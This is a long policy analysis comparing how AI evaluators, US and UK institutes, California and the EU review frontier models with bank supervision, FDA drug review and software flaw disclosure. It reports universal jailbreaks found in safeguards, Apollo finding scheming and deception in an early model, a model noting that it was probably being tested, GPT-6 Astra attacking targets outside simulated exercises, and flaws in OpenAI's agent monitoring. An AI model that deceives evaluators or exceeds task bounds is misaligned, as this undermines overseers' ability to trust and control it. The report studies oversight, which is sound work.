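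The order comes closest to a no-surprises norm by letting a company ask, during development, whether its model crosses a threshold. The company can then learn months ahead that the government will regard the model as dangerous. But the answer covers only that question, and the order does not require officials to share a draft, explain a result by a particular date or test a repaired model. It also creates no legal right against the government, so a developer cannot use it to sue for an explanation. Banks, by contrast, can ask for the basis of a criticism and appeal it.

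BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, compares the signed order with a draft that the president rejected in May. The draft allowed the government up to 90 days, some industry officials wanted 14, and the signed order allows 30. If testing takes three weeks, a developer has little more than a week to make repairs before its partners expect the model. Anthropic later set aside six weeks for security work on its newest model, which is longer than the entire 30-day period. Since the order is voluntary, a developer could wait longer, but it would bear the cost of the delay itself.

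The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the same official set the standard and decide whether a model meets it. Nobody outside the government has both the expertise and the role to catch a mistake. This is a good argument for showing developers the results early, because they may be the only people able to notice a faulty test. But it is also a reason for caution because, as with bank appeals, nobody involved will argue that a finding is too mild.

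The order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing framework. They met the deadline, and a White House official said that talks on next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The White House kept the document secret. It disclosed neither the testing metrics nor the date when companies would start using them (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*), and it would not identify who had seen the framework (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

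Some companies have seen the White House's unpublished AI safety framework. SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported the invitation on August 3. A month later, *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that only the big companies had read the rules and that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups was asking the White House to publish the text.

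The preview was a kind of early feedback, on the standard instead of on a model, and it shows how early feedback can become unfair. A large developer that has read the threshold can prepare for it and perhaps argue about it, while a smaller one may not learn of the threshold until its model crosses it. Publishing the unclassified parts of the framework would give both the same warning.

The text has remained secret since CBS News drew attention to it in September. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement that month. The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the Office of the National Cyber Director later wrote to the group declining to produce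 key documents despite the agreement.

The White House has added other voluntary promises. At the end of September, six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). A new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is to carry it out. Its head, the director of national intelligence Jay Clayton, may let the industry set up an organization to write and police its own safety standards (Daws, 2026, *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*). On October 9, the task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A month later, ABC News noted that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance with the accord. None of these measures yet requires developers to respond to an evaluator's findings.

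### The power to compel sits elsewhere

The US government can force a developer to act, as it did with Anthropic in June, but that power came from neither CAISI's agreements nor the executive order.

In a letter of June 18, the Office of Representative Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department to confirm that it had used an "is informed" notice, an export control tool with which the department tells a particular company that it needs a license for something it could previously export without one. The office also asked how the department distinguished among advanced models and what guidance other developers could use to tell whether they would be next. Five Democratic senators were still asking for the administration's policy in August, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats ask Trump administration for answers on advanced AI models* (2026). They argued that the current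 approach created uncertainty for the industry and for national security.

Bank supervisors can escalate from an informal remark to a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) and then an order, so the bank can see each step coming. American AI oversight has almost nothing between a friendly technical conversation and an emergency letter. A developer cannot tell from CAISI's tone whether another part of the government is about to act. Officials who think a weakness is serious but not an emergency have no suitable way to insist on a repair.

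### Independent groups and the price of access

METR and Apollo Research have even less power to demand access than the government institutes. METR, a nonprofit research group, measures how much an AI system can accomplish without human help. Apollo Research tests mainly for deception and for signs that a model is pursuing goals of its own. The developer decides whether to invite them, which version of the model they get and how long before launch they get it.

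Evaluators often have little time to test a model before its release. METR received OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini about three weeks before their release in April 2025. For GPT-5, released that August, OpenAI also let METR read the model's written reasoning and answered a checklist of questions about how it had trained the model. This access was unusually good, but because it included sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff required the right to review and approve METR's report. METR disclosed this condition in the report and said it had not accepted it for the other reports on its website.

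A right of approval goes well beyond a factual-accuracy review because the company can refuse to approve the report. The disclosure does not show that OpenAI removed or softened anything, and it lets readers take the approval right into account when judging the report. An independent evaluator that wants to see more of a company's secrets may have to give up some control over what it publishes. Bank examiners never have to make this trade because they have a legal right of access.

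Apollo Research's findings have sometimes reached the public through the developer. In May 2025, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that Apollo had tested an early version and found so much scheming and deception that it advised Anthropic not to release that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version. Apollo's advice was about as close as an AI evaluator comes to a formal finding, because it was clear and serious and recommended a specific action. But it had no legal force, and Anthropic chose how to present it.

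An evaluator can also decline to give a conclusion. In January 2026, less than two weeks before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo received two early versions of the model. According to Anthropic's system card, Apollo saw no flagrant misconduct in preliminary tests, but the model often remarked that it was probably being tested. Apollo thought it couldn't learn much without substantial further experiments, which it had no time to run, so it declined to give a formal assessment. Anthropic disclosed this in the card and warned readers not to treat the tests as evidence either way. The right to withhold a conclusion is one of the few forms of leverage an invited evaluator has. If Apollo had handed over its preliminary results without comment, a less careful developer could have presented them as evidence that the model was safe.

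### What California requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and gives public bodies some ability to check.

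SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and describe how much outside evaluators were involved. The law does not require outside testing, but if a developer's framework promises it, the state can enforce that promise.

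The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that hears a serious criticism in private and then publishes a summary implying the opposite would therefore take a legal risk as well as a reputational one. The prohibition is much less useful against a vague summary, and the law lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

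In California, information passes mostly from developers to the state. Developers send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Officials may discuss a concern with the developer before seeking penalties, but the law doesn't require it.

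The law has influenced other states. Ziosi counts New York and Illinois among those with similar frameworks. New York put its oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services, the state's banking and insurance regulator, so some habits of bank supervision may carry over directly to AI oversight.

### What the European Union requires

European Union law comes closest to including every step of a bank examination. The EU's AI Act places special duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does so. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has met or will meet that threshold, which can be well before release. The Commission's AI Office then becomes the developer's regular contact.

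The voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a recognized way to show they comply with the EU AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Signatories with the riskiest models send the AI Office their safety framework and a report on each model. They also agree to have independent outside evaluators test each model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators.

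The Code also requires signatories to give some independent evaluators free access to their models for research after release, and signatories promise not to take legal action over good-faith testing or the publication of results. A company may ask these evaluators to follow its vulnerability disclosure policy, but that policy generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days after the company learns of the finding. Longer delays are allowed only in exceptional cases where publishing sooner would materially increase the risk. The company therefore gets early warning but cannot block publication indefinitely. Because the rule covers only testing after release, it would not have applied to METR's early work on GPT-5.

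Before the AI Office demands documents or access to a model under the Act, it may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer, in which it asks about internal tests and safeguards. It may do the same before the Commission orders a developer to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If, during the dialogue, the developer offers commitments that would deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them legally binding and close the matter. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must tell the developer its preliminary findings and hear its response.

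The EU AI Act requires early notice only at the last stage, before a fine, and leaves earlier conversations to officials' discretion. It also openly allows some negotiation, because a developer can make a commitment in exchange for the end of a case. As a safeguard, that commitment is binding, unlike a private assurance to an AI evaluator. In 2025 the European Commission told signatories that it would at first treat incomplete compliance as good faith and work with them to correct it. Its enforcement powers began only on August 2, 2026, so there is little evidence of how these dialogues work in practice.

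### The arrangements beside a bank examination

| Stage of a bank examination | UK AISI | CAISI and the US framework | METR and Apollo Research | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examiners enter by right | No, by agreement | No, by agreement | No, by invitation | No outside testing required | Yes, the Commission can demand access |
| They discuss problems during the examination | Yes, sometimes over months | Yes, but with no published timetable | Yes, where time allows | Not required | Optional structured dialogue |
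| The bank hears the conclusions before the final report | Terms unpublished | Terms unpublished | Varies; OpenAI had to approve METR's GPT-5 report | No equivalent | Required before a fine |
| The agency issues a formal finding | Some public reports, but no rating or approval | A classified designation for hacking ability; few public CAISI reports | Own report, a passage in a system card or no conclusion | No finding on each model | Commission decision |
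| An MRA requires correction | No | No | No | Developer must follow its own framework | Commission can order changes or a recall |
| The agency can penalize inaction | No | Not under the agreements; export controls are separate | No | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| The bank can appeal | No formal procedure | No right under the executive order | No formal procedure | Through the courts | Through the courts |

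## Whether early feedback gets problems fixed

Developers fix many of the problems that AI evaluators report, sometimes within a day, even though most evaluators have no power to require fixes. It is much less clear whether early feedback leads developers to fix more problems, or whether the fixes last. Most of the evidence on AI comes from the developers themselves. Researchers have studied similar questions with better data in drug review, software security and bank supervision.

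### What OpenAI and Anthropic repaired in 2025

OpenAI and Anthropic published accounts in September 2025, but only OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) gives a repair time. In July 2025 CAISI tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on a user's behalf, and found two new security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the systems the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed both flaws within one business day of hearing about them. Its account does not mention a retest.

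CAISI had early access to ChatGPT Agent but attacked the released version. The one-day repair therefore shows how fast a developer can work when users are exposed, and it may work more slowly on an unreleased product.

CAISI's testers first thought that other protections in the product made the flaws useless to an attacker. After more analysis, they combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the combined attack worked about half the time. If CAISI had reported that first impression and stopped testing, OpenAI would have received falsely reassuring feedback. An evaluator that shares preliminary findings therefore has to keep testing afterwards.

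UK AISI's work on OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse lasted longer and included retesting. It began in May 2025 and continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August, and the two teams met about once a week. The institute's reports led OpenAI to change its product's configuration, how it enforced its policies and how it trained the automated filters that detect dangerous content. OpenAI says it assessed and prioritized the reports, but it does not say how many problems it fully fixed or how long each fix took.

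According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards became substantially stronger. Toward the end, the institute could still find universal jailbreaks, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. OpenAI would probably have noticed a real attacker doing this and closed the account. Since no developer has eliminated jailbreaks, how hard they are to find is a more useful measure than whether they exist.

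Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work on the company's classifiers. The two institutes tested the classifiers before and after release and were in daily contact with Anthropic's engineers during critical phases. Anthropic gives five examples of what they found. It patched some weaknesses directly, and after one universal jailbreak it restructured its safeguards to address the whole class of attack. It was still using the most recent jailbreak to improve its safeguards when it published the account. Anthropic doesn't say how many weaknesses the institutes found in total or how long the repairs took.

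The restructuring is the best example in either account of why early notice might matter, because a developer that learns of a weakness just before launch will be tempted to settle for a patch.

OpenAI and Anthropic were describing partnerships they wanted to continue, and they chose which examples to publish. The institutes supported their accounts. NIST (2025) credited CAISI's work with "concrete security improvements", and UK AISI welcomed the two posts, saying its testing is partly meant to help developers strengthen their systems. But the institutes also benefit from appearing useful. More importantly, none of the reviews held findings back for a final report, so nobody knows how much the companies would have fixed under that arrangement.

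### Fixes in the 2026 system cards

System cards from 2026 give more reason to doubt that fixes last. In its April card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that UK AISI had needed six hours of expert work to find a universal jailbreak for the model's hacking safeguards. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied for the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but UK AISI could not verify that the final safeguards worked because the version it was given had a configuration problem.

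OpenAI also ran separate campaigns with other outside testers and reported that its launch safeguards blocked all the serious hacking jailbreaks they found. This check is useful, but it covers only known jailbreaks.

UK AISI did retest the safeguards of the next model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, describes several rounds in which the institute reported jailbreaks and the company improved its defenses. In every round, the institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and block the jailbreaks that UK AISI had reported, but the institute expected further testing to reveal similar ones.

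OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on specialized chips to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. UK AISI's testers also had advantages that real attackers lack: they knew the exact wording of OpenAI's policies and could see in real time how the classifiers labeled each attempt. The safeguards may therefore have improved between rounds while the testers got better at attacking them at the same pace. To show whether the safeguards improved, UK AISI would have to report how long testers with similar skills and the same information took to break them in each round.

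OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, refused 91.5 percent of requests in the company's hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes the gain to new training techniques, so outside feedback may have contributed little. OpenAI also cites its program of internal and external testing and repair as evidence that the model is more robust, but doesn't separate the effect of the external testing.

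Some reviews find problems in the model's own behavior, which are probably harder to fix. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests from before the model's release. The institute asked Astra to complete simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 had. UK AISI had turned off the classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such attacks, to see what the model would attempt without them. A developer can adjust a classifier in days, but changing what the model attempts probably requires more training. A developer that learns of such a problem shortly before launch can therefore only add a filter or delay the release.

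Evaluators also test the systems that developers use to monitor their own models. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) described weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring. According to Reuters' *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* (2026), OpenAI later said it had patched all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

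### Drug reviews with more meetings

In drug regulation, unlike in the AI cases, communication rules changed across a whole class of reviews. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines. A company submits its trial results and manufacturing data, and the agency reviews them within a target period. If the agency cannot approve the application as it stands, it sends the company a letter listing the deficiencies. The company can then respond and begin another review cycle.

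Another review cycle takes a long time. In a 2014 study in the medical journal JAMA, Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 first applications for new drugs from 2000 to 2012. The agency approved half of them in the first cycle and about 74 percent eventually. Drugs approved in a later cycle reached approval a median of 435 days after the first rejection.

The fifth Prescription Drug User Fee Act, which applied to fiscal years 2013 through 2017, tried to avoid unnecessary extra review cycles by having the FDA talk to applicants more. Under an accompanying agreement with industry, the FDA created a communication program for drugs with new active ingredients and for new biological medicines. The company and the agency met before submission to agree on what a complete application would contain. About halfway through the review, FDA staff called the company to describe any significant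 problems they had found and the information they still needed. Later they sent the company a written summary and then met with it to discuss the remaining problems.

This late meeting resembles the exit meeting in a bank examination, except that FDA staff told companies the meeting would not cover the final decision. An AI evaluator could likewise discuss a jailbreak in detail but decline to say what it will conclude about the model in its report.

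The agreement also required an independent assessment. Eastern Research Group, a consulting firm, observed meetings, interviewed applicants and FDA reviewers, and compared applications in the program with earlier ones. Its final report, published in December 2016, found that first-cycle approvals had become more common.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of earlier feedback. The program also started the FDA's review clock after an initial 60-day check of the application, so a standard review could take 12 months from submission instead of 10, and a priority review eight instead of six. Some applicants may have succeeded in the first cycle because that cycle was longer. The meeting before submission may also have improved the applications. The 2012 law that renewed the fees also created a designation for "breakthrough" therapies, which gave companies more help from the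 agency during development. Every eligible application entered the program at the same time, so the assessors had no comparable current applications outside it.

Early feedback also cannot fix every problem. Among the rejected applications that Sacks and colleagues studied, common problems included uncertainty about the right dose and trials that had measured the wrong outcomes. Weak evidence of benefit was a problem for 76 percent of the drugs that were never approved, compared with 39 percent of those approved later. A company cannot rerun a large trial between a phone call in month six and a decision in month 12. AI developers have an advantage because they can change their safeguards during a review, but they would face a similar problem if an evaluator found a dangerous tendency that only months of new training could remove.

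Approval in the first review cycle does not show that a drug is safer. The company may have fixed the problem, or the agency may have decided to accept it, as critics said it did with the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Measuring an AI review's success by how many models launch on schedule would likewise not show whether problems were fixed or accepted.

The best available evidence on speed and drug safety comes from before the program. In a 2017 JAMA study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010. Of these, 71 (32 percent) later had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal, a new warning of the most serious kind or a safety announcement from the agency. Safety events were about 1.9 times as frequent among medicines the agency approved close to its deadline. They were less than half as frequent among those it reviewed in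 under 200 days.

The medicines reviewed quickly were therefore not the dangerous ones in this sample. They may have been the easier cases, while the FDA's reviewers may have argued about those approved just before a deadline. For AI, the result is a reason to worry about reviews in which a serious problem remains unresolved as a launch date approaches. Early feedback would help if it made the argument over that problem happen several weeks earlier, but not if it only made the argument longer.

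### Software flaws and publication deadlines

Security researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the vendor privately before they tell the public, which gives the vendor time to write a patch before attackers learn of it. Many researchers also set a date on which they will publish, whether or not the patch is ready. The CERT Coordination Center, which passes on reports of flaws to vendors, has traditionally allowed 45 days. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, allows 90 days.

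Most vendors meet Project Zero's deadline. In a review published in February 2022, the team counted 376 flaws it had reported under the 90-day rule from 2019 through 2021. Vendors had fixed 351 of them, or about 93 percent, and declined to fix 14. The other 11 remained unfixed. The average fix took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. Only one flaw in 2021 went past both the deadline and the 14-day extension that the team grants when a patch is nearly ready. Over the three years, Linux developers averaged 25 days per fix, while Microsoft averaged 83.

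These numbers are much better than anything available for AI, because Project Zero records when it reports each flaw and when the vendor fixes it. But the team reports every flaw privately and promptly, so its data contain no late warnings to compare with early ones. The team has also acknowledged that vendors may take its reports more seriously than most, because it is a trusted source and they know it will publish.

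In a 2010 paper in *Information Systems Research*, Ashish Arora and colleagues came closer to measuring the effect of making a flaw public. They combined records from CERT and SecurityFocus, a public database of flaws. They estimated that public disclosure multiplied the hazard rate of patching by nearly 2.5, meaning that a vendor that had not yet released a patch was nearly 2.5 times as likely to release one at any given moment.

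To illustrate the size of that effect, suppose a vendor that has received only a private report has a 1 percent chance of releasing a patch on any given day. It would take 69 days to reach an even chance of having released one. If the daily chance rose to 2.5 percent, it would take about 28 days.

Arora and colleagues also found that vendors patched serious flaws faster and were slower to patch flaws that CERT had not disclosed. Vendors' speed seems to depend on who discloses a flaw as well as how serious it is, which is good news for evaluators with a strong reputation. However, researchers do not choose at random which flaws to publish. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and vendors would hurry to fix those anyway. Arora and colleagues adjusted for differences such as severity, but could not remove this problem entirely.

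Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu offered a theoretical explanation in *Management Science* in 2008. A vendor pays the whole cost of writing a patch quickly but suffers only part of the harm when attackers exploit the flaw, because its customers suffer the rest, so it tends to patch later than would be best overall. A credible publication date shifts some of the customers' loss onto the vendor. In their model, immediate publication exposes customers before a patch exists and permanent secrecy lets the vendor wait, so neither is the best policy.

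If this is right, private notice lets a developer fix a problem, and a publication deadline gives it much of its reason to do so. Most AI reviews give notice without a deadline, as CAISI's mostly have since its public reports stopped. The European Code of Practice is closer to the approach used in software, because it limits how long a company can delay publishing research done after release.

Disclosure deadlines are also harder to apply to jailbreaks than to ordinary software flaws. A programmer can often correct the faulty line of code, but a developer that blocks one jailbreak may leave many similar ones open, as UK AISI expected with GPT-5.6. Publishing the details on day 90 could then help people attack a model that nobody knows how to fix completely. An evaluator could still disclose that the weakness exists and how severe it is, while withholding the method. Project Zero has done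 something similar since July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which vendor and product are affected and when the deadline expires, without technical details.

Even in software, quick patches do not always last. Maddie Stone of Project Zero examined 18 flaws that attackers had exploited in the first half of 2022 before a patch was available. At least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched, and more thorough patches could have prevented them. Partly to give vendors less reason to rush out narrow fixes, Project Zero had changed its rules in 2020 to wait the full 90 days before publishing a flaw's details, even if the vendor patched it sooner. An AI evaluator that praises developers for one-day repairs could encourage the same haste.

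### Bank supervision and risk

There is good evidence that bank supervision makes banks safer. But the main studies measure how much supervision a bank receives, and early feedback is only one part of that.

In a 2020 paper in the *Journal of Finance*, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser used records of how Federal Reserve supervisors spend their time to match and compare similar banks that received different amounts of attention. The Federal Reserve has 12 districts, and its supervisors spend more hours on the largest banks in each district than those banks' size and complexity would explain. A medium-sized bank that is among the largest in its district can therefore receive more attention than a similar bank in a district with many larger banks.

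The banks that received more attention held less risky loans, had more stable earnings and suffered less in industry downturns. They did not grow more slowly or earn lower profits, which is evidence against the common objection that close oversight makes firms safer but less productive. The study doesn't separate the possible reasons for the lower risk. With extra hours, supervisors might find more problems, explain them earlier or follow up more persistently, or managers might be more careful because someone is watching.

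John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche studied the opposite situation, a sudden loss of supervision, in a 2021 paper in the *Review of Financial Studies*. In 1983 the office that supervised savings and loan associations in Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Many of its experienced staff did not move, and examinations became less frequent. The associations did not cause the change, so it resembles an experiment.

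Compared with institutions that had not lost supervision, the affected associations made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital, which absorbs losses less reliably. The region depended heavily on oil, so its associations may have differed from others in ways that are hard to control for. The study is still strong evidence that examinations restrain risk. It provides little evidence about when examiners should give feedback, because an association that misses an examination loses both the inspection and the feedback.

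Marcelo Rezende and Jason Wu addressed timing somewhat more directly in a 2014 paper for the Federal Reserve. US law lets small, healthy banks go 18 months between examinations instead of 12 if their assets are below a threshold. Rezende and Wu compared banks just above and just below the threshold, which are otherwise much alike, and found that more frequent examinations reduced loan losses and raised profits. Banks on the shorter schedule hear about new problems sooner, on average, but they also undergo more examinations.

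The study most relevant to conversation during a review is a 2023 paper by Christoffer Kok and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Intermediation*. It examines the European Union's 2016 stress test, in which banks estimated how they would fare in a severe recession. Supervisors challenged the estimates, and the banks revised or defended them. Using confidential records, Kok and colleagues measured how many of these exchanges each bank had, how long they lasted and how much was at stake.

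Banks in the stress test later reduced their credit risk compared with banks outside it, and those that had faced more intensive questioning reduced it more. The study did not find a similar effect from higher capital requirements or from the test's publicity. This seems to conflict with the software evidence, where publicity mattered. One explanation is that European banks know the people questioning them can impose requirements later, so they listen even without a threat of publication. Software vendors, like most AI developers in voluntary reviews, have no such reason to listen to people who report flaws.

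Kok and colleagues also found that questioning worked only where a bank already had a strong risk culture. If AI developers are similar, early feedback will mainly help companies that already manage risk well, which need it least. Supervisors probably also questioned some banks more closely because they were worried about them, which makes cause and effect harder to separate. The study measured the amount of conversation, so it cannot show whether the same questions would have worked as well in one letter at the end.

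### An experiment on AI reviews

An experiment could answer the question directly by varying when developers hear about weaknesses while keeping the amount of testing the same. Evaluators would test a model for a fixed period and record each weakness and its severity before telling the developer anything. They would report a randomly chosen half of the weaknesses immediately and the rest at the end of testing, still some weeks before release.

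Before release, a separate team would check the fixes without knowing which weaknesses the developer had heard about early. It would use held-out tests, which the developer has never seen. The main result would be the share of weaknesses in each group with a fix that passed those tests. The evaluators could also compare the severity ratings in their final report with their original ratings. Early feedback would be softening the findings if ratings fell more often for weaknesses the developer had heard about early and no new facts explained the difference.

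Evaluators have to randomly assign whole families of related weaknesses, rather than individual weaknesses, to early or late feedback. A developer that hears about one disguised request may improve a classifier so that it also blocks five others, including some that the evaluators are holding back. If a family were split between the two groups, these fixes would make late feedback look better than it is.

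The experiment would need more findings than any one review is likely to produce. Suppose developers make lasting fixes for 50 percent of the weaknesses they hear about late and 70 percent of those they hear about early. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, evaluators would need about 93 independent weaknesses in each group. UK AISI sent OpenAI somewhat more than a dozen reports over about three months in 2025, so evaluators would have to combine results from perhaps a dozen campaigns of that size, and more if many of the weaknesses were related.

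Some people will object to withholding any known weakness. The objection is weaker before release, when the public cannot yet use the model, but developers often use new models internally for weeks or months. Evaluators should therefore exclude from the experiment any weakness that could cause serious harm during internal use, and report it at once. The experiment would then provide less evidence about the most serious findings, for which early warning may matter most.

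The same experiment could also test publication deadlines. For a random half of the campaigns, the evaluator would promise to publish a general description of every unfixed weakness on a set date after release. If the evidence from software also applies to AI, early notice should increase fixes more in those campaigns than in the others.

Until someone runs such an experiment, evaluators could at least record when they found each weakness, when they told the developer, when the developer changed something and when the change passed a new test. Project Zero has shown that a small team can keep such records for years. The records would show how often developers leave a reported weakness unfixed at launch, which neither OpenAI nor Anthropic disclosed in 2025. They would not prove that early feedback causes better fixes, because evaluators tend to report the most alarming weaknesses first and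 developers tend to fix those fastest.

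## How continuous dialogue can delay or soften findings

Reviewers who talk with a firm throughout a review learn more about it, but they can keep talking when they should be writing a formal finding. Critics say this happened at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in 2023, and in the FDA's review of the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. Investigators later obtained internal records in both cases, so we know much of what officials knew and when.

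A review can fail because reviewers miss a problem, raise it late, or describe it in weaker words than the evidence warrants. Talking with a firm's staff usually helps reviewers see problems, since the staff know things that outsiders don't. But it can delay findings, because every meeting gives the firm another chance to promise progress. It can also soften them, because reviewers who must face the same managers next week may choose gentler words.

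### What supervisors knew about Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank served technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets grew from about $50 billion at the start of 2018 to more than $200 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds. Those bonds lost market value when interest rates rose sharply in 2022. About 94 percent of the bank's deposits were not federally insured, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew more than $40 billion the next day and were asking for another $100 billion when California's banking regulator closed the bank on March 10.

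The Federal Reserve supervised the bank through its regional branch in San Francisco, together with the California regulator. In the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* of its April 2023 review, the agency's staff put much of the blame on the bank's directors and managers. They also concluded that supervisors had missed some weaknesses and acted too slowly on others. The agency's Office of Inspector General (OIG), its internal watchdog, reached similar conclusions that September in the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). The two reviews give this sequence:

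| Date | What supervisors saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Deposits came mainly from investment firms and could leave suddenly | Issued a Matter Requiring Attention (MRA) on liquidity, but gave liquidity the top rating |
| February 2021 | Weak controls over information technology | Issued findings and told the bank that an enforcement action was coming, then dropped the action |
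| May 2021 | The bank was growing faster than its ability to manage risk | Issued two MRAs and left all ratings unchanged |
| November 2021 | Basic flaws in the bank's liquidity stress tests and emergency funding plan | Issued six findings and put off new ratings by six months |
| May 2022 | An ineffective board, risk program and internal audit | Issued three urgent findings |
| August 2022 | The same weaknesses, plus a shortfall in the bank's own stress test | Lowered the overall rating to "less than satisfactory" but still rated liquidity satisfactory |
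| November 2022 | Unreliable models of interest rate risk | Issued an MRA and planned another downgrade |
| December 2022 | Clients had moved out $49 billion during the year | Sent a memo to senior Federal Reserve officials |
| February 2023 | Unrealized losses had reached 110 percent of the bank's capital by the previous autumn | Briefed the Federal Reserve's governors |
| March 10, 2023 | The bank failed | Still had an enforcement agreement in draft |

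The bank had 31 open findings when it failed, about three times as many as its peers. The oldest dated from June 2019, according to the Federal Reserve. Twelve were Matters Requiring Immediate Attention, the more urgent kind. Fifteen of the 31 concerned technology, data security or outside vendors, six concerned liquidity, and only one concerned interest rates.

Supervisors did not fully see how quickly Silicon Valley Bank's depositors could withdraw their money. One of their standard measures counted most deposits as stable funding, and both they and the bank's managers seem to have assumed that clients were loyal. The Federal Reserve also based its suggested examiner hours for each topic on a formula designed for smaller banks. For 2019, the formula gave 4,870 hours for the bank, including 3,920 for credit and 50 for liquidity.

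Supervisors saw the bank's weak management long before they acted on it. A new and larger team took over in mid-2021 and considered lowering the bank's governance rating that autumn. The previous team had rated the bank's management satisfactory only that May, so officials decided they needed more evidence. They downgraded the rating in August 2022 and then began drafting a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement agreement in which a bank commits to fixing problems, but after more than seven months they had still not delivered it.

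The supervisors also used weaker words than their evidence justified. In their 2020 and 2021 examinations, they found problems with how the bank handled interest rate risk but mentioned them only as written advisories or verbal observations. They did not issue an MRA on the subject until November 2022.

Liquidity is a more revealing example, because supervisors and managers used the same mild word for a serious problem. From July 2022 a regulation required the bank to hold enough easily sold assets to survive 30 days of stress, and the bank's own test showed that it did not. Both sides called the gap an "operational" shortfall, which implied that the bank only needed better arrangements for turning its securities into cash. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* concluded that the bank had apparently broken the regulation, and that an urgent finding telling it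 to raise cash immediately would have been appropriate. Supervisors instead told the bank in the August ratings letter that it had "a sufficient buffer".

### How the bank improved its results without reducing its risk

The bank twice responded to bad results by changing the assumptions in its models.

One of these models estimated how much the value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities would change if interest rates moved. The results had breached the bank's own limits on and off since 2017. In April 2022 managers began assuming that depositors would keep their money in the bank longer, and the measured risk fell.

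Suppose a bank holds $100 of bonds that lose $6 in value when interest rates rise by one percentage point. Higher rates also reduce the present value of what the bank owes, and the reduction is larger if the bank can wait longer to pay. If the bank assumes that depositors will withdraw their money soon, the reduction might be $2, for a net loss of $4. If it assumes that they will keep their money there for years, the reduction might be $4, for a net loss of $2. The estimated loss has halved, but the bank still owns the same bonds. Silicon Valley Bank actually took on more risk that spring, because it was removing hedges against rising rates.

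The other change was to the liquidity stress test. By the end of August 2022 the 30-day shortfall had reached about $18 billion. In October managers changed two assumptions, reducing the bank's apparent need by about $8 billion and $5 billion. The Federal Reserve could not establish what the managers intended, but its reviewers thought the timing should have worried supervisors.

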